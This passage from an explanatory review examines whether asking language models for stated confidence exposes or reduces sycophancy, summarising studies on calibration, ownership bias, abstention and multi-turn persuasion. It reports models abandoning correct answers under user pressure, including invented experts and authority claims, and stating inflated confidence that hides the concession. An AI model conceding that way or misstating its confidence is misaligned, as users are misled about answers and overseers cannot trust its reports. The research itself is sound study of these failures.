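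The prompt also seems to affect how confidence relates to accuracy. When Miao and Ungar asked a model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the activation directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked it to give a rating and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so that higher confidence went with activity typical of lower accuracy. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect". The name may be misleading, since they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to do both tasks was apparently enough to cause the effect. This is worrying because most confidence requests ask for both in one reply, but the result comes from small models and needs checking in larger ones.

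According to Miao and Ungar's summary of *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model forms the confidence it later states around the time it finishes its answer, then stores it and retrieves it when asked. Kumaran therefore trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity −0.01). At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstaining and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the readiness to commit therefore emerges with the answer, not from the question alone.

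Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two small models (3 billion parameters each) had answered wrongly but with high stated confidence. They then replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, changed nothing else, and asked for the confidence again. In some cases the stated confidence fell sharply, and they used these cases to trace the components that had raised it.

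A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced much of each model's internal preference for high numbers over low ones. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections in each model removed 74–79% of that preference. Much the same components appeared on different sets of questions, and they responded to whichever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right. This suggests a general tendency towards high numbers that is separate from the recall of facts.

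Steering against ten of these components cut Llama-3.2-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.020. The steered model's Brier score was 0.161, about what a model that is right 20% of the time would get by always stating 20%. Steering removed the inflated confidence, but these scores do not show that the model's stated confidence became better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

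*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a similar default in Qwen3-4B, which writes assertively unless features linked to uncertainty override this. The study also compared three ways for a model to show doubt: hedging in words, declining to answer and giving a low number. Overconfidence was worst with numbers, which is how models are usually asked to state their confidence.

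### Does confidence guide what a model does?

If stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, changing its confidence should change its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by adding "abstain" as a fifth option to four-option questions. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and was right on 69.1% of the rest, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The token probability of its original answer predicted abstaining far better than question difficulty did.

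The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the real answers and the abstain option, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model required before answering.

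This is strong evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it doesn't establish that this something is confidence. To build the steering direction, the researchers compared questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with questions on which it barely did. The direction may therefore encode a preference for answering as well as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and adding that preference would reduce abstention.

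In all four models in that study, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability. Kumaran later steered Gemma 4 along the part of its stated-confidence direction not shared with token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with.

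Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost *λ* points and abstaining scored 0. A model with a probability *c* of being right should answer only if it expects to gain:

$$c - (1 - c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

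With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only when it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% under penalties of 10 or more, yet its decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

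All ten models would have scored better if a simple program had applied the formula to their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated confidence was useful but the models failed to use it. However, the scores with the program were still below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Whatever the quality of the confidence numbers, much of the improvement must have come from answering fewer questions.

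The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given what each prompt required. In the experiments where confidence guided behaviour, the model simply chose whether to answer or abstain, often with a reminder to be careful, whereas in those of Wang and colleagues it had to work out from a penalty how sure it needed to be. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also includes a test in which the prompt stated the required confidence outright. GPT-4o abstained more as the requirement rose, but it followed the instruction loosely. When its confidence in an answer, measured by token probability, was 80%, it abstained half the time even though the prompt required only about 46%.

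Whether a model abstained also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the strictest setting. They also left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions. Confidence can influence whether a model answers, but a user who asks for a number cannot assume that the model will abstain when the number is low.

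### The same answer as the model's own and as the user's

How readily a model stands by an answer may depend partly on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) reached this conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* while investigating why tuned models are worse calibrated than base models. The cause could be the extra training or the chat format, which divides a conversation into user and model turns. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in three ways: the base model, the tuned model without the chat format, and the tuned model with it.

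The training caused most of the loss in calibration. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7, while accuracy improved slightly at both steps. Asking the models for their confidence didn't improve calibration. When they gave a percentage for each of the four options in a question, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format.

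Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed tuned models a question with an answer already filled in and asked how likely it was to be right. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own turn, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They did this for all four options, so the model's "own" answer was often one that it would not have chosen. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn:

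| How the researchers measured confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The increase varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. The increase also appeared on school maths problems, common misconceptions and questions without fixed options. A model's confidence in the four options should total 100%, since only one can be right. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

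The researchers call this "ownership bias" and suggest reducing it by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for confidence. This improved calibration with every method. However, three of every four answers in the test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence overall would have reduced the error. A more useful test would measure whether the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones when a model rates only the answer it chose.

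Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this result with agreement bias, because deference to users should have led to higher ratings for answers from the user. But the user in their experiment expressed no opinion. The message introduced a multiple-choice question "(with answer)" and asked whether "the answer" was correct. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the user claimed to believe something or objected to what the model had said. The other version of the prompt in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment also asked about "your answer" instead of "the answer", which may account for some of the increase.

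The two biases also involve different comparisons. Agreement bias depends on whether the user endorses an answer, and ownership bias depends on whose turn the answer appears in. A model could show both. For example, it might state 40% confidence in a wrong answer presented without comment, 55% when the user claims to believe it, and 70% when it appears in the model's own reply. These figures are invented, but neither set of experiments rules them out.

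If the biases do combine in this way, concessions would be harder to spot. A model that gives in to a user repeats the user's answer in its own turn, so the answer then looks like the model's own. The experiment suggests that an answer's appearance in the model's turn could be enough to raise confidence, because the researchers had put the answers there themselves. A user who then asked "How confident are you?" would get a higher number partly because the model had already agreed.

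### Which kind of performance

A model's stated confidence carries some information. On questions without user pressure, it separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. Its link to later decisions is also too consistent for the model to have made the number up only to satisfy the prompt.

There is also little sign that models adjust their stated confidence to the stakes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it barely moved as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. An accurate probability should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right and should change only the decision to answer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count the result as a failure to take the penalty into account.

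The evidence suggests that when a prompt asks a model for the chance that its answer is right, the number it gives depends in large part on how likely the model is to stick to that answer. Readers who take "90%" to mean that nine in ten such answers are right will often be misled, and would do better to take it as a sign that the model would repeat the answer even if it could say "I don't know".

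Kumaran suggests that training may be responsible, if it rewards confidence for setting the right tone and level of caution without checking it against the facts. Tuned models' poor calibration fits this explanation, but Kumaran did not test base models in the abstention experiment, so the cause remains uncertain.

The distinction matters for agreement bias because a user can change which answer a model will commit to. If stated confidence tracks that commitment, it could stay high when the model adopts a user's mistake, and so fail to reveal the error.

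## Whether asking for confidence changes the answer

Even if the stated confidence doesn't reveal a user's mistake, asking for it could still help by making the model less likely to adopt the mistake. Testing this requires an experiment with four conditions. Researchers have run parts of it, mostly on models that are now old.

### The four conditions

The researcher puts the same questions to a model with and without a user's wrong opinion, and does each of these with and without the confidence request. Call accuracy *A*, and add a subscript *o* when the prompt contains the opinion and *r* when it contains the request. The request then reduces agreement bias by

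$$(A - A_{o}) - (A_{r} - A_{or})$$

The table gives four invented results, in percent.

| What the request does | No opinion, no request | Wrong opinion, no request | No opinion, request | Wrong opinion, request | Reduction in agreement bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds hedging only | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Reduces agreement | 80 | 60 | 80 | 72 | 12 |
| Spoils answers to neutral questions | 80 | 60 | 68 | 60 | 12 |
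| Improves all answers | 80 | 60 | 88 | 68 | 0 |

Suppose that, in the first row, the model's average stated confidence is 85% when the user offers no opinion and 65% when the user offers a wrong one. The lower confidence warns the user but doesn't improve the answer. The drop also doesn't measure the effect of asking for confidence, because the model states a number only in the two conditions where it is asked for one.

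The second and third rows both show a reduction of 12 points. In the second, users with a wrong opinion get 12 more right answers per hundred. In the third, they get no more right answers, and users without an opinion get 12 fewer. The last row shows no reduction, although everyone gets eight more right answers. A paper that reported only the reduction, and not accuracy, could therefore make the third row look like a success and the last like a failure.

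Asking for confidence can change a model's answers without changing its overall accuracy. If accuracy is 80% both with and without the request, the model may have given the same answers, or the request may have made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the answers question by question.

The experiment would be more informative if it also included users who are right. A control line of similar length that doesn't mention confidence would help too, because any extra text in a prompt can shift a model's answers.

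The experiment also needs a lot of questions. If the four sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the reduction in the second row is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8(0.2) + 0.6(0.4) + 0.8(0.2) + 0.72(0.28)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the uncertainty is about 9 points, so a 12-point reduction could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, it is under 3 points. Comparing the answers question by question usually makes the estimate more precise.

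### When the model reads the request

The position of the request determines what it can affect. A language model writes from left to right, so for a prompt *x* (including any user opinion), a request *r*, an answer *a* and a stated number *c*,

$$p(a, c \mid x, r) = p(a \mid x, r)\; p(c \mid x, r, a)$$

A common prompt asks the model for an answer followed by a confidence score. The score comes too late to change the answer, but the request for it can still do so because the model reads the request before writing anything.

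If the prompt asks for the confidence number before the answer, a model that has just written "40%" may answer differently from one that has written "95%". However, the model is then rating its chance of answering correctly, since it has not yet given an answer to rate.

Asking for confidence in a separate call, after the model has finished its answer, can't affect that answer. Kumaran's experiments on committing and abstaining asked this way, so they provide evidence about the confidence the model reports, but not about whether asking for it changes answers.

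When a user asks "How confident are you?" in the next message of the same conversation, the model has already answered but can now change its answer. Of the ways to ask for confidence, this one most resembles asking "Are you sure?" An experiment that uses it should count revisions from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

These distinctions are less clear for models that reason before answering. Such a model may consider its confidence before it settles on an answer, even if it states that confidence last in the visible reply.

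### Removing the request from neutral questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the half of the experiment in which the user has no opinion. They ran their open models, the newest from the Qwen3 family, on eight tasks with and without the confidence request. The confidence prompts asked for the answer first and then the number. To compare tasks with different numbers of options, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1.

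Tuned models averaged 0.367 when asked for their confidence and 0.370 when not asked. Base models averaged 0.405 or 0.413 when asked, depending on the prompt, and 0.405 when not asked. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but given the uncertainty in the figures, asking could still have raised or lowered the tuned models' score by a few points. Because these are averages over many models, a gain in one model could also cancel a loss in another.

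Asking for confidence slightly lowered the average token probability of base models' answers, from 0.62 to 0.57 or 0.60, but did not change their accuracy. Tuned models showed no reliable change.

This makes the third row of the invented table unlikely as a general pattern, at least for small and medium open models. The main question is still open, because asking for confidence could still change the answer when a user is pushing for a particular one, even if it has no effect on neutral questions.

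In another test, Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the task, which resembled user pressure a little more closely. Some remarks criticised the model's earlier work, some praised it, and some were nonsense, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families.

| Remark before the task | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
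|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability. Irrelevant text raised stated confidence slightly more than criticism did, so much of the increase may come from having extra text in the prompt. Praise raised it only about 0.15 points more than irrelevant text did.

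The remarks didn't favour any answer, so this doesn't test agreement, but it shows why the four-condition experiment needs a control line. Without one, a researcher who added a user's opinion and saw stated confidence change couldn't tell whether the model was responding to the opinion or to the longer prompt.

### One wrong suggestion

The closest match to the full design is in an appendix to *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024), a study of how user suggestions affect uncertainty estimates. Four models read the beginning of a conversation and predicted how it would end. In one example, the model had to predict whether two people dividing up camping supplies would both be satisfied. There were 800 such questions, and a simulated user sometimes suggested an answer.

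The questions were hard. Each had two possible answers, and without any suggestion or confidence request, the models were right only 51–62% of the time. A wrong suggestion cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 16.6% and Qwen2 72B's from 55.3% to 34.3%. Llama was therefore repeating the user's mistake more than 80% of the time. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models mostly defer to users on problems they cannot solve.

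The researchers repeated the test with a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first without the rating and then with it.

| Model | Loss when the user is wrong | Gain when the user is right | Loss plus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 → 38.0 | 31.2 → 25.6 | 76.5 → 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.2 → 40.1 | 41.8 → 38.2 | 81.0 → 78.3 |
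| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 → 34.8 | 28.9 → 25.5 | 67.4 → 60.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 21.0 → 25.1 | 18.0 → 19.9 | 39.1 → 44.9 |

When asked to rate their confidence, two models lost less accuracy to wrong suggestions and two lost more. The average loss fell only from 36.0 to 34.5 points. With 800 questions, the standard error of each model's change is about three points if the sets of answers are independent, and only Llama's improvement is clearly larger than that.

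Sicilia and colleagues give accuracy levels only for the prompt without the rating. A smaller loss could therefore reflect a lower starting point, as in the third row of the invented table. The last column avoids this problem because the starting accuracy cancels:

$$(A - A_{\text{wrong}}) + (A_{\text{right}} - A) = A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}$$

By this measure, three of the four models followed the user less when they had to give a rating. But Llama and Mixtral did so whether the user was right or wrong. Llama's accuracy fell less when the user was wrong and also rose less when the user was right, much as Qwen-Plus's did when Liu and colleagues told it not to accommodate users. The rating seems to have made Llama less responsive to suggestions in general, without making it better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

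A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the rating replaced the answer. Instead of writing "yes" or "no", the model rated the outcome from 1 ("not likely at all") to 10 ("almost certainly"), and the researchers counted anything above 5 as a yes. A model that would have put 2 without a suggestion could move three points towards the user under pressure, to 5, and still count as saying no. This may explain some of Llama's improvement.

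Rating the likelihood of an event also differs from rating the likelihood that an answer is right. A person who is sure that a negotiation will fail would rate its chance of success at 1 and their confidence in that answer at 10. So these results are at least as relevant to asking for a numerical forecast as to asking for confidence.

### Persuasion over several turns

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested the effect of asking models for their confidence under heavier pressure. Psychologists had found that people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly, and the researchers wanted to see whether repeated confidence ratings would have the same effect on language models. Their results are mixed, although they concluded that asking for confidence makes models easier to persuade.

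The test used 1,236 yes/no questions from three sets, covering general knowledge, medical research, and whether a short text contains implicit hatred. GPT-4o had been highly confident on all of them. The user first asserted the wrong answer, then argued for it over the following turns by repeating it, reasoning, citing invented experts or appealing to emotion. GPT-4o wrote these arguments and was allowed to make up facts.

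In half of the tests, the opening question also asked the model to follow its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 5. The tests covered six models: GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.3-70B. Resistance was the percentage of correct answers that a model kept through all four turns.

The researchers tested plain persuasion and six versions with an added tactic, such as a note giving the user a supervisory role, invented statistics, or an instruction that gave the model low self-esteem. Averaged over these versions, asking for confidence lowered resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average. Qwen 2.5-72B's resistance fell by 6 to 25 points on every question set under every version.

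Asking for confidence has a less consistent effect under plain persuasion, which is closest to what an ordinary user might do. The table shows resistance in percent for the other five models, first without the request for confidence and then with it.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Implicit hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 → 82.9 | 42.9 → 43.3 | 88.2 → 62.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 → 28.8 | 12.7 → 11.2 | 7.2 → 7.6 |
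| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 → 7.0 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 → 45.2 | 4.7 → 28.1 | 45.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 → 52.9 | 28.8 → 25.1 | 61.1 → 4.9 |

With Qwen 2.5-72B included, resistance to plain persuasion fell in ten combinations and rose in eight. GPT-4o-mini's resistance hardly changed on the two factual sets. Its large average loss came from the hatred questions and the added tactics. When the user claimed authority, for example, its resistance on general knowledge was 82.5% without the confidence request and 40.2% with it. The experiment doesn't show why combining the request with a claim to authority made the model so much easier to persuade.

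The largest fall, in Qwen 2.5-7B, was also on the hatred questions. Whether a text is implicitly hateful is partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that strong initial confidence on these questions does not make the answer objectively clear. A changed answer to one of them is therefore weaker evidence of harmful agreement than a changed answer about a fact.

Llama 3.2-3B became more resistant on all three sets, but it started with almost no resistance. Even when asked for its confidence, it abandoned more than 90% of its correct answers to factual questions. Mistral 7B's gains were much larger and would be impressive if they held up.

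Huang and colleagues later tested other defences on smaller sets of questions on which each model had changed a right answer at least once. On the general knowledge questions in these sets, Mistral's resistance to plain persuasion was 58.6% without a request for its confidence and 20.3% with one, the reverse of the main result. The questions with and without the request were different, so this isn't a clean comparison either. But a reversal this large makes it hard to believe that the request reliably protects Mistral.

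Asking for confidence made most models more resistant when the user applied three tactics at once. Excluding Qwen 2.5-72B, resistance rose in 12 of 15 combinations, mostly by less than five points. The researchers chose the most effective tactics separately for each condition, so the user's arguments were not always the same. Still, if asking for confidence generally weakened models' resistance, resistance should have fallen here too.

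The study's measure of resistance is also a problem, because the paper gives two formulas for it. One counts an initially wrong answer as resistant, because the model has no right answer to abandon. The other includes only conversations that begin with a right answer. The published counts fit the second formula. Llama 3.2-3B began 2,704 conversations with a right answer and kept it in 231 of them, or 8.5%, which is close to the average of the table's three results for that model with the confidence request.

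That removes the crudest distortion, but starting accuracy still matters. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when it isn't asked for its confidence, and keeps 40 of those answers under pressure, so its resistance is 50%. When it is asked, it gets 60 right and keeps 36, so its resistance is 60%. Resistance rises by ten points, but the user ends up with four fewer right answers. This could happen if asking for confidence mainly made the model get questions wrong from the start that it would otherwise have answered correctly but likely given up under pressure.

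Huang and colleagues' tables don't compare starting accuracy with and without the request, so they can't rule out that asking for confidence changes it. Zhang and colleagues' null result makes a large average change less likely, but it doesn't settle the question for GPT-4o-mini, which they did not test in this way.

The resistance score also differs from what a user would see. After each turn, the researchers asked the model the question again and kept that exchange out of the conversation. In one conversation without the confidence request, GPT-4o-mini first answered correctly that the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story. Its reply to the user's first objection began with "No", so a user would have thought that the model gave in at once, but the separate check registered a change only at the fourth turn.

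Huang and colleagues suggest three explanations for the drops in resistance. Stating confidence might bring out hidden doubt, the number might have little connection to anything stable inside the model, or the extra task might make it harder for the model to keep its answer. None of these explains why asking would lower resistance in some models and raise it in others, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. A control that asked for a different score from 0 to 5, such as how interesting the question is, would at least test the third explanation.

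Based on these tests, asking a model how confident it is does not appear to reliably reduce its tendency to agree with users. The request often has almost no effect on the answer. When the effect is large, it can go in either direction depending on the model, the question and the kind of pressure, so someone who adds the request as protection cannot know in advance whether it will help.

All of these models are also well behind current ones, and results from small or old models may not carry over. Some related work uses newer models, but often without testing whether asking for confidence changes the answer. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence score with web search switched off and then on. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy on factual questions from 75.5% to 90.7% and worsened the models' calibration. But both conditions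 included the confidence request, so the comparison measures the effect of search, not of the request.

### Wording changes that do reduce agreement

Other changes to a prompt have had much clearer effects, which suggests that prompts can influence agreement even if asking for confidence is a poor way to do it. In tests by Huang and colleagues on smaller sets of questions, an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" raised resistance in all six models when there was no confidence request. Resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0% in GPT-4o-mini and from 13.1% to 39.2% in Llama 3.3-70B, but by less than three points in Qwen 2.5-7B.

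That instruction could make a model reject valid corrections. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because the user was always wrong and a model that refused to change its mind would have scored perfectly.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, started with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships and health. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that ...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that ..."), along with negative and third-person versions. They collected replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded every reply from 0 to 15 for signs of agreement bias, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

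Scores were near zero for questions, higher for statements, higher still for beliefs, and highest for convictions. The models also scored higher when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt described what "the user" believed. The content of the claim was the same each time, so the models were responding to how committed the user sounded.

The researchers then tried turning statements into questions before the model responded. In one version, the model restated the user's claim as a question and answered that. In another, a separate model rewrote the claim and passed on only the question. For comparison, they told the model to respond "without being sycophantic". In the control condition, the model repeated the user's words before responding, so that repetition alone couldn't explain the difference.

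Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the grades. In this model, a difference of *d* between two conditions multiplies the odds of scoring above any given level by $e^{d}$. The last column of the table applies this conversion to their estimates.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimate | Odds relative to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it, then respond (control) | 1.13 | 1.00 |
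| Repeat it, then respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Restate it as a question, then respond | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Pass only the question to the responding model | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Restating the user's claim as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when the responding model did not receive the original statement. A model that receives only "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" has no user opinion to agree with. In terms of the four conditions, the rewriting changes a wrong-opinion prompt into a no-opinion prompt. A confidence request leaves the opinion in the prompt, so the model must still avoid being swayed by it.

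The size of this effect isn't directly comparable to the accuracy losses that Sicilia and colleagues measured. Dubois and colleagues used questions with no right answers, so a lower score means less flattery and deference but not necessarily a better reply. Both graders were also among the models they tested. They used single messages, whereas a user who has already argued for a claim cannot take it back by phrasing the next message as a question.

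Asking a neutral question in a first message has no drawback for the user. It also works alongside a confidence request, because the model has no stated opinion to follow. Any confidence it then gives at least refers to an answer that the user did not supply.

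## What user pressure does to confidence

A user who opens with a neutral question may still disagree with the answer. Ideally, the model's confidence would then fall if the user had given a good reason for doubt and otherwise stay about the same. Experiments show three ways this can fail. The model may switch to a wrong answer while its confidence stays high, which hides the fact that it gave in to the user. It may keep a right answer while its confidence falls sharply, which makes the user's mistake look plausible. Or its confidence may fall after any message, even one saying that the answer was right, so the drop doesn't help the user judge the answer.

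### How much a challenge should count

We can only tell whether a model overreacts to a challenge if we know how large a reasonable reaction would be. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, designed an experiment in which the size of a reasonable reaction can be calculated. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left the real model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

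Suppose a model has confidence *c* in its first answer, and an adviser who is right with probability *q* picks the other option. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that the model should now have in its first answer:

$$c' = \frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}$$

If the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. If the same adviser agrees, it should rise to 90%. In this example, an ideal reasoner's confidence changes more after disagreement (17 points) than after agreement (10 points). The researchers therefore compared each change in the model's confidence with the ideal change, instead of comparing the two changes with each other.

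When the first answer was hidden, supporting advice moved the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B about 1.1 times as far as it should have, while opposing advice moved it 2.58 times as far. In the example, a drop 2.58 times as large as it should be would take confidence from 80% to about 37%. The model would then switch to an answer it should still consider less likely than its first.

The formula also shows when switching is reasonable. The new confidence falls below one half exactly when *c* is less than *q*, so a model should keep any answer in which it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. Gemma's actual switching points were much higher:

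| Adviser's accuracy | Model should switch if its confidence was below | Model usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, and the prompt stated that this was random chance. Gemma still usually gave up answers in which it had up to 77% confidence.

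In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer stays visible, and this made Gemma much less likely to change it. After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 85.0% of the time when it was hidden. When the second message contained no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was 0.21 too high even though it had received no new evidence. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, showing it made no difference to how often Gemma switched, which fits the ownership bias described earlier.

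After the researchers subtracted this boost, opposing advice still counted for about twice what it should have. When the first answer is visible, the two errors partly cancel, so confidence after opposing advice is only 0.09 too high on average. That small average error could easily result from the model holding too firmly to its answer on some questions and conceding needlessly on others.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is more than agreement bias, because a model that simply deferred to others should also give too much weight to advice that supports its answer. They found the same two tendencies in GPT-4o. However, their adviser was another model with a stated accuracy. A user who writes "you're wrong" has no stated accuracy, so nobody can calculate exactly how far the model's confidence should fall. The experiment also measured confidence as a corrected token probability, not as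 a number that the model stated.

### Four signals in one conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) recorded stated confidence alongside three other signals in the same conversations. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then received one of four messages. The user asked for the answer again, agreed with it, called it wrong and gave a wrong alternative, or called it wrong and gave the right answer.

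The other signals were the token score (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities), P(True), and a probe. Tran trained the probe to predict from the model's activations whether the model's first answer was right, then applied it unchanged to the second answer. The model got 59.5% of the questions right at first. The table shows its accuracy after the user's message and the average change in each signal. Each signal is on a scale from 0 to 1.

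| User's message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token score | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Supplies the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

Stated confidence fell every time, even when the user wrote "Yes, that's correct", which lowered it by 0.10. It fell nearly as much when the user supplied the right answer as when the user supplied a wrong one, although accuracy rose by 25 points with the right answer and fell by 15 with a wrong one. The fall in confidence therefore didn't indicate whether the user had helped.

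The token score rose most when the user asked again or agreed, probably because the answer was already in the conversation and a model can easily predict text it has just written.

P(True) changed more sensibly. It barely moved on average unless the user pushed a wrong answer, and then it fell mostly in the 30 cases where the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. In those cases it dropped by 0.85 on average. When asked whether the wrong answer it had written under pressure was true, the model gave "true" a far lower probability than it had given for its original answer.

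Tran also calculated calibration and AUROC before and after the misleading message, using 195 questions on which the model gave a usable confidence number both times.

| Signal | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Token score | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Probe | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |

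The model's stated confidence was about 30 percentage points too low on average, both before and after it was misled. Before the pressure, it stated 28% confidence on average and was right 59% of the time. Afterward, it stated 10% and was right 44% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) still fell, which on its own would suggest that calibration had improved. ECE fell because it counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, and fewer answers were overconfident after the pressure.

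The rise in AUROC is a more encouraging result for asking about confidence. Before the pressure, the model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards, it was better at this than the token score. With 195 questions, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.04, so the rise is probably real for this model and these questions. But a reader would have to compare stated confidence across many answers to benefit, because a single answer marked "10%" looks like one to discard.

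An average stated confidence of 28% is also oddly low for a tuned model, since the figures usually cluster near the top of the scale. The way Tran asked for the number may have produced unusual replies, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the stated-confidence rows.

### The answer changes and confidence stays high

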